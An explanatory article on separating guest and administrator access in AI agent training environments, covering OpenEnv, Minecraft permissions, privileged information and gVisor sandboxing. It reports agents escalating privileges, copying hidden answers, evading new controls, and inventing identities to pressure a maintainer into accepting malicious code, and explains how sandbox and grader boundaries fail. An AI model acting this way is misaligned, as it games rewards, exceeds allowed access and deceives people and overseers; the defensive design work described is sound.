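# Sandboxing and access tiers in agent training environments: guest and administrator access to a simulated world

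## Guests, administrators and the boundary between them

A language model that only answers questions can learn from text, but an agent that runs commands, edits files or clicks through web pages over many steps needs somewhere to act. Its developers build simulated worlds for this, such as games, copies of websites and disposable computers. The agent is a guest who can look around and act in these worlds. The administrators are the people and programs running the exercise, and they can reset the world, read parts of it that the agent never sees, set the score, and open or close the connection to the internet.

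An access tier is a named set of rights given to one class of user, program or agent. Guest access lets an agent observe and act inside its world. Administrator access lets its holder change the world itself, including its state, clock, rules, score, lifetime and network boundary. Keeping the two tiers apart has become urgent enough to delay training. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

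### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for this and divides the training loop into three stages. First, the current model works on a task inside its world. Next, a program called the grader scores the attempt, for example by running tests on the result. Finally, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. One attempt, from start to score, is called a rollout. Evaluation works in nearly the same way, but it uses the scores to measure the model and leaves the parameters unchanged.

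*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task at Amazon, which consists of a reported software issue, a code repository at a fixed version and a set of tests. The agent gets a computer with the repository on it and alternates between generating text and running commands. When it stops, the trainer (the program that runs the training loop) extracts the agent's changes, applies them to a clean copy on a second computer, runs the tests there and passes the result to the learning algorithm.

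A short list of permitted actions would be much easier to police than a whole computer, but software work consists largely of installing packages, starting services, reading error messages and trying again. Huang and colleagues conclude that the practice environment must be close enough to a real machine to run unmodified build tools, browsers and phone emulators. It also has to keep its state, so that a package installed early in the attempt is still there an hour later. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, its guide to isolating agents under test, that developers often can't say in advance which tools a task will need.

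An agent usually acts inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that carries out the agent's actions. The sandbox runs on a host, which is a physical or virtual machine. A set of services called the control plane creates, configures, resets and deletes sandboxes. A guest can have broad rights inside its sandbox. Amazon's agents, for example, run as "root", the Linux account with full privileges. This is still guest access in the sense used here, because an agent with root can delete every file in its sandbox but cannot reset the sandbox, extend its own time limit or write its own score.

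Training requires administrator powers, because every rollout must begin from a known state, end at some point and be scored. The agent can't have these powers, or the score stops measuring what it should. An agent that could reset its world could retry until it got lucky and present the lucky run as its only one. OpenEnv, an open-source framework for building simulated worlds, separates the two roles. Its guide, *Simulation vs Production Mode*, explains that the training program calls the functions that reset the world, advance it and read its state, while the agent gets tools.

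### Five parties and their rights

A division between the agent and "the administrators" is too coarse for most purposes, because several parties have a legitimate claim to some administrator rights but hardly any of them need every right.

| Party | Rights it needs | Rights it should lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Observe the world, run commands and edit files in it, use approved network destinations | Reset, clock, score, hidden tests and answers, network rules |
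| Environment builder | Assemble the starting state, the tests and the reference answers | Access to rollouts in progress |
| Trainer | Create, reset and end sandboxes, choose a task's network rules, read scores, update the model | Control of the hosts and of other teams' sandboxes |
| Grader | Read the finished work, hold the expected answers, issue the score | Power over the world while the agent is working |
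| Platform operator | Run the hosts, the network and the control plane, set quotas, stop any job | Influence over individual scores |

The right-hand column is somewhat idealized. At Amazon the training job runs the graders, so trainer and grader are in effect one party. Both belong to the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. But the account that creates and deletes sandboxes can do so only in its own section of the cluster, and it cannot create network policies.

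Builders are harder to separate from guests because at DeepSeek many of them are agents too. Writing thousands of practice worlds by hand is impractical, so the company has agents build them on the same platform that it later uses for training. A model could be a builder in one job and a guest in the next, so its access rights have to depend on its role. Huang and colleagues give the two roles separate accounts and delete leftover build data before packaging a world, since the guest would otherwise have access to any reference answer left on the disk, which only the grader should have.

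### Four boundaries and a way around them

Guest and administrator access depends most directly on the boundary between the agent and the controls of its world. In Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, the controlling program sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in. DeepSeek goes further by putting trusted training servers and untrusted sandboxes on separate networks, connected by a single gateway. If this boundary fails, an agent may be able to read hidden state or issue instructions as though it were the trainer.

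A second boundary separates the sandbox from its host. The sandbox is usually a container, which shares the host's operating-system kernel, or a virtual machine, which runs its own. An agent that took control of the host could interfere with every sandbox on it, and DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers, or 800 small virtual machines, on a single node.

Even on a secure host, sandboxes need to be isolated from each other. Otherwise one agent could copy or disrupt another's work, and each rollout's score would depend partly on what other agents did.

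The boundary between agent and grader is difficult to maintain because grading most programming tasks requires running the code that the agent wrote. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that this code can report false results, change the tests around it or tamper with the process that collects its outputs. The agent can therefore interfere with grading through its code even after it has stopped working.

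These boundaries are separate in principle but can fail together. Amazon grades in sandboxes, so weak isolation between neighbours on a cluster can also let an agent reach the grader. In a check of an earlier deployment, Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated workload on the cluster could run commands inside sandboxes. They note that a workload with the same access to a grading sandbox could change its files and the reward.

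Other writers divide the subject differently. AISI's guide classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the host and the network. That scheme suits a laboratory worried about damage, but it leaves out the grader. Houlamy and colleagues, who want to prevent false scores, isolate the agent from the grader and the test cases from one another, but they assume that the technology separating the sandbox from the host works. Training needs all four boundaries because it risks both damage and false scores.

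Network access can undermine all of these boundaries. An agent with a connection might find the task's answer on a public website even if the grader is isolated, leave a message for an agent in another sandbox, or reach the control plane. Cutting the connection would prevent this, but many tasks need to download software, so operators usually write an allowlist, which specifies the only destinations or operations permitted. DeepSeek's training framework, for example, can let a sandbox download Python packages but not JavaScript ones.

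An allowlist limits what an agent can contact directly, but the agent may be able to affect much more. A package server is a shared service, meaning a program outside the sandboxes that many of them can reach, and it has its own connections and privileges. The agent's transitive reach is everything it could affect through such services. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, which Houlamy and colleagues cite, agents got past network controls through flaws in a package server they were allowed to use.

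### Three principles from older systems

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem when many people first shared one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for protecting users from each other, and two of them recur in the design of training environments.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. An agent repairing a bug does not need to manage the cluster its sandbox runs on, so Amazon's sandboxes contain no credential for managing it. Even an agent that gains complete control of its sandbox will not find such a credential there.

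Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Suppose a sandbox may download packages during setup but must be offline once the task begins. If the system checks permission only when a connection opens, a connection left over from setup will keep working during the task. Checking all traffic against the current rules would block that connection.

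Privilege separation came later and is easily confused with "separation of privilege", an item on the 1975 list, which is the rule that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) uses "privilege separation" to mean splitting a single program into a small part that holds special rights and a larger part that holds few or none. Its example is OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. An unprivileged process handles all the traffic from the network, where an attack would arrive. When it needs something signed with the server's private key, it sends a request to a privileged process, which checks that the request is allowed at that moment and returns the signature but never the key. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can make only a short list of requests to the privileged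 one.

This carries over to agents quite directly. The exposed part runs the agent's code, and the privileged part holds the answers and issues the score. Separating them also reduces the amount of critical code to inspect, a benefit that Provos and colleagues saw and that applies here too.

### A sound wall with the wrong gate

All three principles concern how to enforce rules, not whether the rules are good. The isolation mechanism is the technology that enforces a boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine. The access policy is the set of rules for what may cross that boundary, and even a perfect mechanism will enforce a bad policy as written.

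AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that isolated it from the rest of AISI's systems. Staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

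No isolation mechanism failed, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines. The agents gained no access beyond what the policy granted, and the things they changed were outside the institute, namely accounts, messages and proposed code on other people's services. Agents in separate sandboxes still communicated over the internet. One left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left there.

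AISI now says that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries, and it is adding finer network controls. These will help, but Houlamy and colleagues note that a policy listing permitted destinations cannot govern what an agent does once it reaches one. A site that hosts useful code also accepts uploads. To allow downloads but refuse uploads, the policy has to distinguish between operations, so some component has to inspect them.

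### Why a learning agent is a different kind of guest

So far the agent could be any untrusted user, and much of the older security literature applies unchanged. But two features of training make the agent harder to contain than the users Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. Saltzer and Schroeder could rely partly on contracts and fences, and on most users not knowing where the weak points are. A contract doesn't restrain a training process, and the many attempts an agent makes during training make it more likely to find the weak points.

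Amazon's production runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes each. If roughly half were for grading, each run had about 13,000 attempts. A flaw that an agent would stumble on in only one attempt out of 10,000 would then have about a 73% chance of turning up at least once in a run (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^13,000), assuming that the attempts are independent. DeepSeek's platform handles around 3 million sandboxes a day in a single production unit, across training and evaluation. At that scale, an agent is quite likely to hit a flaw that no human tester ever did.

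The second feature is what happens next. A person who finds an open door may or may not use it again. A training algorithm makes whatever earned reward more likely, and it has no separate record of whether the reward was deserved. Amazon's runs used a method called group relative policy optimization, which compares several attempts at the same task. In its standard form, attempt *i* gets the weight

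A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. A positive weight makes the actions in that attempt more likely and a negative weight makes them less likely. Imagine eight attempts at a hard task. Seven honest ones fail and score 0, and one finds the expected answers in a place where they shouldn't be, copies them and scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the honest attempts get −0.38 each and the boundary crossing gets +2.65. Without the crossing, all eight would have scored 0 and the group would have taught the model nothing. On tasks that the model cannot yet solve, in other words, an illegitimate success may be the only lesson available. The usual name for a high score obtained in a way that the designers did not intend is reward hacking.

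Agents may also be most likely to start crossing the boundary when tasks are hard. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and in a number of its runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed. AISI adds that this can't be the full explanation, since some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

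Reinforcement favours crossing a boundary only when doing so raises the agent's score. Training does not reinforce a break-in to the host that leaves the score unchanged, and it discourages one that makes the agent fail its task. The boundary between agent and grader is therefore especially important, because it largely determines whether breaching any of the others raises the score.

It is harder to say how strongly this operates in practice. AISI's agents were being evaluated, not trained, so whatever disposition they showed was already there. Huang and colleagues report that during DeepSeek's production training and evaluation, some agents searched platform files and internal communication channels for leftover answers, and others looked for existing solutions through the package servers they could reach. They give incidents but not rates, so we can't tell whether the searching increased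 as training went on. After they restricted access to those files and channels, one agent tried to get around the new controls and corrupted a file system badly enough to shut it down.

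## One world with two interfaces: OpenEnv and Minecraft

Builders of simulated worlds usually give the trainer and the agent separate interfaces, but they still have to stop the agent from using the trainer's. OpenEnv does this mostly by leaving the trainer's functions out of the agent's interface. In Minecraft, which researchers have used as a training world for about a decade, any player can type an administrator's command, but the server refuses it unless the player has permission.

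### The trainer's functions and the agent's tools

OpenEnv packages a world as a server, so different training programs can use it in the same way. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), a committee has coordinated the project since June 2026. Its members include Nvidia, Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

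The trainer runs the world through three functions. The reset() function starts a new episode, OpenEnv's word for a rollout. The step() function carries out one action and returns an observation, and state() returns internal information that the observations leave out. According to Hugging Face's reference manual, *Core API*, whoever calls reset() can choose the random seed and, in worlds with a catalogue of tasks, the next task. The basic state record holds only an identifier and a step count, but a builder can add anything the world tracks.

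OpenEnv can give the agent tools, such as one that searches a document, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for letting models find and call tools. Hugging Face's *MCP Tools in OpenEnv Environments* recommends MCP when the world runs in its own container or on another machine, and considers it unnecessary when the tools are just functions in the training script. It presents this as a matter of convenience, but the choice also affects security, because a separate server can refuse a request, whereas code running inside the trainer's own process can usually reach whatever the trainer can.

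Most of OpenEnv's worlds, including Wordle, chess and web browsing, define their own action types, and only a handful use MCP so far. A proposal to make MCP the standard for all agent actions is still under review. In both designs, the trainer submits the agent's actions through step().

### One tool call in simulation mode

OpenEnv calls the training setup simulation mode. Suppose an agent needs to look up a figure to answer a question about a company's accounts. The trainer has already called reset() and fetched the list of tools, each with a description and the arguments it accepts. The model writes a tool's name and some arguments. This is only text, so nothing has happened in the world yet.

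The trainer then packs the tool's name and arguments into an action and passes it to step(). The server recognizes the action as a tool call, runs the tool and returns an observation with the tool's result. The observation can also include a reward for the turn and a flag marking the end of the episode. The trainer either gives the result to the model for its next turn or stops.

The agent controls only which tool runs and with what arguments. The episode advances only when the trainer calls step(). The world's code calculates the rewards, and the trainer adds them up. The episode ends when the world's code marks it as done or when it reaches the trainer's turn limit.

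The trainer also decides how much of the observation the model sees. Hugging Face builds the reward and the end-of-episode flag into the base class for observations, so they come with the tool's result. In the tutorial's sample loop, the model receives the whole observation. A designer who wants to hide the running score from the agent would have to remove it first.

A failed call returns one of five labels, which distinguish, for example, a tool that doesn't exist from one that timed out. The training code can use these labels to separate an agent's mistakes from faults in the world, and Hugging Face points out that the two often deserve different rewards.

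*MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a training framework built on the same protocol, divides the work in a similar way. The agent reaches each world's tools through a gateway, while a separate layer prepares the world, maintains it through the episode and scoring, and then resets or destroys it. The world must last through scoring because the reward often depends on its final condition. In a coding task, for example, a hidden test suite may run in the same container that the agent has edited. The agent can't use the reset function, but it can change the environment in which the tests run. Amazon avoids this by running the tests on a second, clean computer.

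### What an agent could do with reset or state

An agent that solves a task on one attempt in ten would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of solving it at least once if it could call reset() and try up to 20 times before handing in a result. Since reset() also accepts a seed and a task number, the agent could instead choose an easy task or return to a seed it had already solved.

Letting the agent call reset() would also teach it that its mistakes have no lasting consequences. An agent that can restore a customer database after deleting it in training has little reason to be careful. That carelessness would do damage in a real company, where nobody can call reset().

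Letting the agent read the state causes a different problem. In Wordle, the player must work out a five-letter word from hints about earlier guesses. If the state record contained the word and the agent could read it, it would win on the first guess every time and earn a perfect reward. Training would then reinforce looking up the word instead of reasoning from the hints.

OpenAI describes a similar case in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could submit inputs to the hidden library and check whether the outputs matched. The agent got past the boundary around the library when it found that it could write files into the environment where the library was stored. This gave it direct access to the program, which it copied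 into its own submission. It received a positive reward, so training reinforced this behavior.

### What disappears in production mode

After training, an agent may use the same tools in a live service. OpenEnv has a production mode for this, which removes the web addresses for reset, step and state. Calls then go straight to the tools, skipping the reward calculation, the step count and the end-of-episode check.

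| Route into the world | Meant for | Simulation mode | Production mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses for reset, step and state | Trainer | Open | Removed |
| WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection used for the same operations | Trainer | Open | Open unless the operator restricts it |
| MCP tool interface | Agent | Open | Open |

Simulation mode is the default, so a developer who puts a world online and forgets to change the setting exposes every control.

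Builders can also register a tool for one mode only. OpenEnv's guide to the two modes uses a function that scores a candidate answer as its example of a simulation-only tool. But the agent can use the tools in simulation mode, so a builder who registered the real grader this way could let the agent test its answers before submitting one.

### Enforced in code or left to convention

OpenEnv enforces some of this split in code. It raises an error if a builder names a tool "reset", "step", "state" or "close". The check covers only names, so a tool called "restart" that did the same thing as "reset" would pass. Production mode gives firmer protection by leaving out the web addresses, so a request to one fails no matter who sends it.

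OpenEnv's guide describes the WebSocket connection as infrastructure that agents should not reach, and makes operators responsible for restricting it through the network, a login or a gateway. But the reference manual lists it among the "safe" connections that remain in production mode, even though the manual also defines WebSocket messages for reset, step and state. A diagram in Hugging Face's client code leaves the connection out of production mode. An operator who had read only the manual or the code would see no reason to block it.

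The client code, which runs on the caller's side, also uses the word "production" confusingly. The client for tool-based worlds accepts only the "production" setting, but it sends every tool call through step() unless a separate switch is on. The same client object also has a reset() method, and the sample code calls reset() just before calling a tool. This is fine while the trainer holds the object, but a developer who passed it to code that the agent controls would give the agent both interfaces.

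The tool interface is also open in simulation mode, so an agent that connected to it without going through the trainer could call tools without using up steps. How much that helped the agent would depend on whether it had connected to the same copy of the world that the trainer was scoring.

OpenEnv's developers have a written rule that agents cannot reset, and they have used it to assess new designs. In May 2026, burtenshaw (2026), in *[RFC 007] add Environment dataset (taskset) RFC*, proposed attaching datasets of tasks to worlds. The coding agent Claude Code wrote reviews of the proposal that repeatedly cited the rule. It objected that step() would by default move on to the next task in the dataset, so the agent's actions would have the side effect of choosing tasks, which is the trainer's job. It also objected that an agent with access to the client object could read the correct answers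 directly from the dataset. The reviews contradict each other on details, including whether step() or reset() moves to the next task, so they are better evidence that the rule exists than that the proposal would have broken it.

Whether convention is enough depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only output chess moves can't open a WebSocket connection, so leaving reset() out of its options is sufficient. If an agent has a command line on a machine that can reach the server, it could call reset() anyway, so its access has to be technically blocked.

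### Minecraft's permission levels

In Minecraft, players dig up blocks and build with them in a huge generated landscape. They type commands into the chat window, and the server rejects any command that requires a higher permission level than the player has. The Java Edition, which most research platforms use, has five levels, and each includes the rights of the ones below it.

| Level | What it adds | Closest party in training |
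|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary play, such as moving, digging, building and chatting | Agent |
| 1 | Building in the protected area around the starting point | None |
| 2 | Commands that give items, teleport players, place blocks, or set the time and weather | Trainer or environment builder |
| 3 | Removing and banning players, appointing operators | Platform operator |
| 4 | Saving and stopping the server | Platform operator |

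Level 2 already counts as administrator access because its holder can change the world's state and clock. A new operator gets level 4 by default, which is the opposite of least privilege. A research platform that only needs to set up and restart scenes could manage with level 2.

*The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues) describes the first widely used research platform, Microsoft's Malmo, which dates from 2016. An experimenter writes a file with two sections. The server section sets conditions such as terrain, time and weather, and the agent section lists what the agent can observe and do. This is much the same division as OpenEnv's, although the experimenter can put quite powerful abilities in the agent section, including teleportation.

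Cai, Mu and colleagues released MineStudio, a more recent platform, at the end of 2024. Its agents have a player's keys and mouse, while the experimenter's code can send operator commands through a separate function. Restarting the game for every rollout would be slow, so MineStudio offers a fast reset made of these commands. The reset kills the player's character, removes creatures and loose items, sets the time and weather, and teleports the character to a new place in the same world.

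The fast reset doesn't restore the landscape, so holes and buildings from earlier rollouts remain. An agent is unlikely to come across them because its destination is random, and they hardly matter for learning to chop wood. They would matter if one agent could leave something useful for the next, as AISI's agents did on GitHub. *MCP-Universe RL* also resets and reuses worlds to save time, so its isolation between rollouts also depends on how thorough the reset is.

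### Seeing the screen or querying the game

Some Minecraft agents play the way a person does. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues trained one that sees the screen and chooses key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second. Its actions don't include free typing, so it can't enter commands in the chat window, even on a server that would accept them. Li, Wang and colleagues used a vision-language model in *JARVIS-VLA* (2025), where the agent also plays with keyboard and mouse.

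Other agents act through a programming interface. In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write short programs that controlled a character through Mineflayer, a software library for Minecraft bots. Mineflayer can find the nearest block of a given type, even behind solid rock, because Minecraft's server sends every player's computer the full contents of the surrounding terrain. The ordinary game just doesn't draw what the player couldn't see. The server therefore enforces the rules on commands but relies on the player's software to hide ore.

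The approach is still in use. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of language-model agents on Mindcraft, a platform built on the same library. The approach suits research on planning and cooperation, where having to learn to steer a character from pixels would be a hindrance. But results from the two kinds of agent aren't comparable, because an agent that can query the terrain around it finds diamonds with much less searching than one that has to dig.

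Voyager also shows how a shared account can defeat the server's permission check. Its setup instructions include enabling cheats, which let players use operator commands, and its supporting code issues such commands through the character that GPT-4's programs control. The server couldn't distinguish the researchers' commands from the model's, so something other than the permission system kept the model from giving itself diamonds.

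### Privileged information

A trainer may want to use hidden state even when the agent must not have it. In *A New Learning Paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) introduced the term "privileged information" for information available during training but not afterwards.

One way to use it is through a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. After each action, the training algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

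A = r + γV(h′, s′) − V(h, s)

r is the reward for the action, V is the critic's prediction, h is everything the agent has observed so far, and s is the hidden state. Primes mark values after the action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If A is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and training makes it more likely. The hidden state affects how strongly training reinforces an action, but the agent chooses its actions from h alone, and the trainer can discard the critic after training.

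Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained robots this way in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*. The critic received the simulator's exact state, and the agent received camera images. In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2021) showed why h is useful even to a critic that has the full state. For example, a room might contain four chests, one with a diamond inside, and a sign that tells the player which one. An agent that has read the sign is likely to do better than one that hasn't, but the room's state is the same in both cases. A critic given only that state would make the same prediction for both agents, which can bias the training.

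The other common method is to train a teacher with access to the hidden state and have the agent imitate it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues did this for driving in *Learning by Cheating* (2019). Their teacher received the exact layout of the road and the position of every vehicle, and the student learned to imitate the teacher from camera images.

A student can struggle to learn from a teacher that has information the student lacks. In the room with the chests, the teacher sees the diamond and goes straight to the right chest. A student that can't see the diamond learns only that the teacher opens each chest about a quarter of the time. If finding the diamond gives a reward of 1, copying the teacher earns 0.25 on average. If reading the sign carries a penalty of 0.1, reading it and then opening the right chest would earn 0.9, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it doesn't need the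 sign. Weihs and colleagues (2021) call this problem the imitation gap in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. Their method has the student rely more on its own trial and error in situations where it can't follow the teacher.

Privileged information is compatible with a strict boundary because only the trainer has permission to read the state. But the hidden facts must vary between rollouts. If the diamond were always in the same chest, the agent would memorize the location in its parameters. Group relative policy optimization, the method Amazon used, has no critic, so the grader is usually the component with privileged access in that kind of training.

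### The post with the impossible timestamp

OpenAI's report describes another training task, in which an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site. According to the instructions, the post's "updated" time had to be exactly noon UTC on April 22, 2025, but the agent's interface had no function for setting the time.

The agent explored its surroundings widely and discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights. It used these rights to alter the permission settings and give itself the system's highest privileges, then got into a relevant running process and changed the post's timestamp. The boundary between the agent and the controls of its world had failed.

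Leaving the function out of the interface meant that the agent had no convenient way to change the time, but the change was not forbidden. Forbidding it would have required a component to reject the attempt, as Minecraft's server rejects a command from a player without the right permission level. The equivalent check was useless here because the browser already had operator rights.

Running the browser under an ordinary account would have closed this route. Running the site on a separate machine would have been safer, because an agent with full control of its own machine still wouldn't have controlled the site. For the same reason, Amazon's agents can run as root without much harm. When something sensitive has to stay inside the sandbox, the operator needs access controls that apply even to root users, which DeepSeek has built.

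It's debatable how badly the agent behaved. It had an explicit instruction about the time, and OpenAI mentions no rule against what the agent did. OpenAI also concedes that finding hidden shortcuts can be desirable and that the line is hard to draw in training. Still, rewriting a computer's permission settings goes well beyond what someone asking for a social media post would expect. The agent could have reported that the interface didn't allow the change, though an honest report would probably have scored nothing.

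OpenAI says the model received a positive reward in cases like this one. DeepSeek's account left open whether such probing increases during training. OpenAI reviewed its agents' written reasoning and found that it increased during one run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. That run may not be typical, since OpenAI was looking for the causes of an incident that had already happened. But one would expect such probing to increase if it is rewarded.

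The probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but at the scale of its training it can't ensure that every problem has an intended solution. Error labels like OpenEnv's would help with some of these tasks, because a trainer could discard rollouts where a tool timed out instead of scoring them. The labels would probably have missed the social media task, where a function was missing rather than broken.

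## Isolating the sandbox from its host: gVisor at Tencent

The agent in OpenAI's social media task took full control of the machine it was working on. In a large training run, that machine is usually one of many sandboxes on the same host, so an agent that controls its sandbox must still be prevented from taking over the host. For this, the Chinese technology company Tencent relies on gVisor, an open-source program from Google that stands between the sandbox and the host's operating system. In April 2026, Tencent's engineers published results from more than 74,000 tests, each run with and without gVisor.

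### Kernels and system calls

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the machine's memory, disks and network connections, and ordinary programs can use these only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. During a system call, the processor switches from the program's code to the kernel's. The kernel carries out or rejects the request, and the program then continues with the result.

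Linux has several hundred system calls, and researchers regularly find bugs in the kernel code that implements them. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits such a bug can end up controlling it too. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel an agent's program can reach. Suppose, for example, that an agent is repairing software and runs a test that opens a settings file.

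### Opening a file in an ordinary container

A tool called runc sets up most ordinary containers, and the host's kernel handles all their system calls. Three kernel features confine the containers. Namespaces give each container its own view of the system, so the path to the settings file leads to the container's copy, and the host's files don't appear. Control groups, or cgroups, limit the container's memory and processor time. A system-call filter rejects any call that isn't on a list of allowed calls.

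The filter allows the test's request because few programs can run without opening files. The kernel looks up the path, checks the permissions and returns a file descriptor, a number the test uses to read the file.

All this protection is part of the same kernel that the agent's program calls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on container clusters, points out that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Docker, the best-known container software, lets 361 system calls through by default. A stricter filter would leave less to attack, but according to gVisor's security introduction, a filter has to be tailored to the program, and developers often can't predict which programs an agent will need.

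Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five products with their default settings and found that Daytona ran its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's filter. A program inside a container could read the host's kernel version and disk serial numbers.

### Opening the same file in gVisor

The main part of gVisor is the Sentry, a replacement kernel that runs on the host as an ordinary program. It reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits. When the test makes a system call to open its file, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it. If the file is in a temporary directory that exists only in the sandbox's memory, the Sentry can open it without requesting it from the host.

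The Sentry normally doesn't have permission to open files on the host's disk. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it sends a request to a companion process called the Gofer, which opens the file and returns a descriptor. The Sentry can use the descriptor to read that file but not to open others. This is privilege separation, as in OpenSSH, where the exposed process receives a signature but never the signing key. An optional setting called directfs lets the Sentry open files itself.

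An agent trying to reach the host would first need to exploit a bug in the Sentry. The agent would then control a process that can make only 84 different host system calls, by Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count, so it would usually need a second bug in the host's kernel or the Gofer. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to exist in both.

### Opening the same file in a Firecracker microVM

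Amazon's cloud division, AWS, developed Firecracker to run microVMs, which are virtual machines with very few devices. Each microVM has its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the test's request by looking up the path on a virtual disk. If the data it needs is already in the guest's memory, the host does nothing.

Otherwise, the guest kernel requests blocks of data from the virtual disk. The processor leaves the virtual machine, and the Firecracker program on the host reads the blocks from a large file that holds the disk's contents. The host's kernel receives only a request to read part of that large file, and the settings file's name stays inside the virtual machine.

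An agent that took over the guest kernel would still be inside the virtual machine. To get out, it would need a bug in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. AWS gave each microVM only a network connection, a disk and a keyboard with one button, partly to reduce this risk. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020) also describes a "jailer" that confines the Firecracker program itself. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that its filter allows 55 system calls. An attacker who took over Firecracker would probably still need a flaw in the jailer or the host's kernel, although a bug in KVM could bypass both Firecracker and the jailer.

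### Published flaws

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the security flaws published for each mechanism between May 2024 and May 2026.

| | Ordinary container (runc) | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | Host's kernel | Sentry | Guest kernel |
| Host system calls permitted | 361, directly from the agent's program, with Docker's default filter | 84, from the Sentry | 55, from Firecracker |
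| Published flaws | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Flaws that might allow an escape | 4 | 0 | 2 |

These numbers are too small to rank the mechanisms, and they leave out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period. Many of those flaws involve hardware or features that an agent can't reach. But an agent might be able to escape a container through any flaw that an ordinary program can trigger, whereas in a microVM the same flaw would usually give it control of only the guest kernel.

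Firecracker's two flaws, both from 2026, were the first in the study's records to count clearly as possible escapes. One could let a guest write outside its permitted memory in the Firecracker process, and the other could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Nobody has published a complete host takeover using either flaw. The study found no published flaws in libkrun, another microVM engine, but that doesn't prove libkrun is safe. Its developers don't run automated bug-hunting tests on it, so perhaps nobody has looked hard enough.

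### Why Tencent chose gVisor

Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for agent training. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, explain the choice mainly by security and cost. Tencent wanted to expose less of the host's kernel than a container does, without maintaining a guest kernel for every sandbox. gVisor also fits into the Docker and Kubernetes systems that Tencent already used and works better with graphics processors than microVMs do.

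Another reason was that gVisor runs inside ordinary virtual machines. MicroVMs can do this only where one virtual machine is allowed inside another, which some cloud providers permit, but it is usually slower and not every rented machine supports it. Tan and colleagues slightly overstate the limit when they say that microVMs must run directly on physical machines.

Other companies isolate their sandboxes differently. Yan and colleagues note that Moonshot uses Firecracker for its Kimi K3 model. Amazon trains in ordinary containers, and DeepSeek offers several isolation mechanisms on one platform.

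### 74,379 comparisons

gVisor's weakness is that the Sentry has to imitate Linux, so programs in the sandbox can't use any feature its developers haven't reimplemented. Tencent therefore ran the same 74,379 test cases in ordinary containers and in gVisor. These came from ten collections of programming tasks, four of which accounted for most of the cases. The cases probably included known correct solutions, since in some collections nearly all of them passed.

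| Collection | Cases | Passed in ordinary containers | Passed in gVisor before fixes | Passed in gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
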